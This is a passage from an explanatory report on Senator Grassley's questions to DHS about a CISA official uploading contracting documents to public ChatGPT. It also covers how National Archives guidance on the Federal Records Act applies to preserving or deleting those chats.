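### Grassley's eight questions

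In his letter of 5 February 2026, Grassley asked for most of the information an outside assessment would need. The table paraphrases his questions and shows what each answer would help decide.

| Grassley's question | What the answer would help decide |
|---|---|
| 1. Is each of Politico's allegations accurate? | Whether Gottumukkala uploaded contracting documents, and when |
| 2. Why did he seek and receive permission? | Whether CISA considered sensitive documents before approving the exception |
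| 3. What was the "short-term and limited" scope of his use, and what was the actual scope? | Whether he exceeded the exception |
| 4. Did he receive any guidance? | Whether anyone told him what he could not upload |
| 5. Which documents did he upload? | How sensitive they were, and which laws protected them |
| 6. What did the internal review find? | What DHS concluded about the cause and the harm |
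| 7. Did anyone ask OpenAI to remove the documents, and if not, why not? | Whether DHS tried to limit the exposure |
| 8. Has he kept using public ChatGPT for official business, and does he plan to? | Whether the risk ended in summer 2025 |

The list of documents matters most, because without it nobody outside DHS can check the review's conclusions. If the reviewers found no harm, they might have meant that the contracts were already public, that training was switched off, or only that they had seen no sign of misuse. The first would nearly settle the matter, but the last would leave it open. Grassley asked for an unredacted copy of the review, which should give their reason.

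His question about removal needs a follow-up about how OpenAI responded. A removal request in August 2025 might have achieved little while the court's preservation order was in force, but it would show that DHS had tried to regain control of the files. OpenAI's answer might also have revealed which copies existed.

Grassley did not directly ask which ChatGPT plan Gottumukkala used, whether the training setting was on, or whether OpenAI's staff had opened the chats. Some of this information might appear in the records Grassley requested about the scope and the guidance. OpenAI would probably have to supply the rest.

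### Asking for deletion without destroying federal records

Agencies may destroy federal records only under schedules approved by the National Archives. An official who deletes a chat to protect a contract could therefore be destroying a record that the government must keep.

The National Archives explained how the Federal Records Act applies to AI in a memo dated 21 August 2026, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*. Under the Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, information is a federal record only if an agency made or received it under federal law or in connection with public business. The agency must also keep it, or have reason to keep it, as evidence of the agency's activities or for the information it contains.

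The contracts are the simplest part. If CISA still had the originals, deleting OpenAI's copies would not destroy the agency's records of its purchases.

It is less clear whether ChatGPT's replies were records, because the agency has not necessarily "received" text that the chatbot generates and OpenAI retains. A summary that Gottumukkala never used was therefore probably not a record, but CISA would probably have to keep one that he saved on its systems and relied on.

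The security review could have made the whole conversation a federal record. The Archives gives the example of a security department that suspects an employee of misusing resources, captures a log of the employee's AI use and relies on it in an investigation. The log then becomes a federal record. If DHS saved Gottumukkala's chats for its review, the same reasoning would apply to them.

Chats that DHS had not yet saved might also have needed protection. The Archives advises agencies to treat AI material as a record if they determine they need it for legal or business reasons. Agencies' record-keeping policies must also allow "proper scrutiny by the Congress." Once the alerts led to an inquiry, DHS had a strong reason to keep the prompts, replies and list of attachments.

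DHS can satisfy both duties by copying the conversation to one of its approved systems and then asking OpenAI to delete its version. DHS would need to keep the saved copy for as long as the schedule for its investigation files required. The Archives lets agencies destroy some short-lived records once they no longer need them, but only if they need them for less than 180 days and have no financial or legal obligation to keep them.

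If Gottumukkala used a personal account, DHS would probably have needed him to hand over the conversations from his chat history. Officials said he went over the uploaded material with them, which is consistent with this, but nobody has said whether DHS saved the chats. If he used a Temporary Chat, there may have been no history to copy, and DHS would have had to rely on its own network records or ask OpenAI.

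The Archives issued its guidance a year after the uploads, so DHS did not have it during the review. The Federal Records Act already applied, though, and deleting the chats before copying them could have removed the best evidence of what Gottumukkala uploaded.
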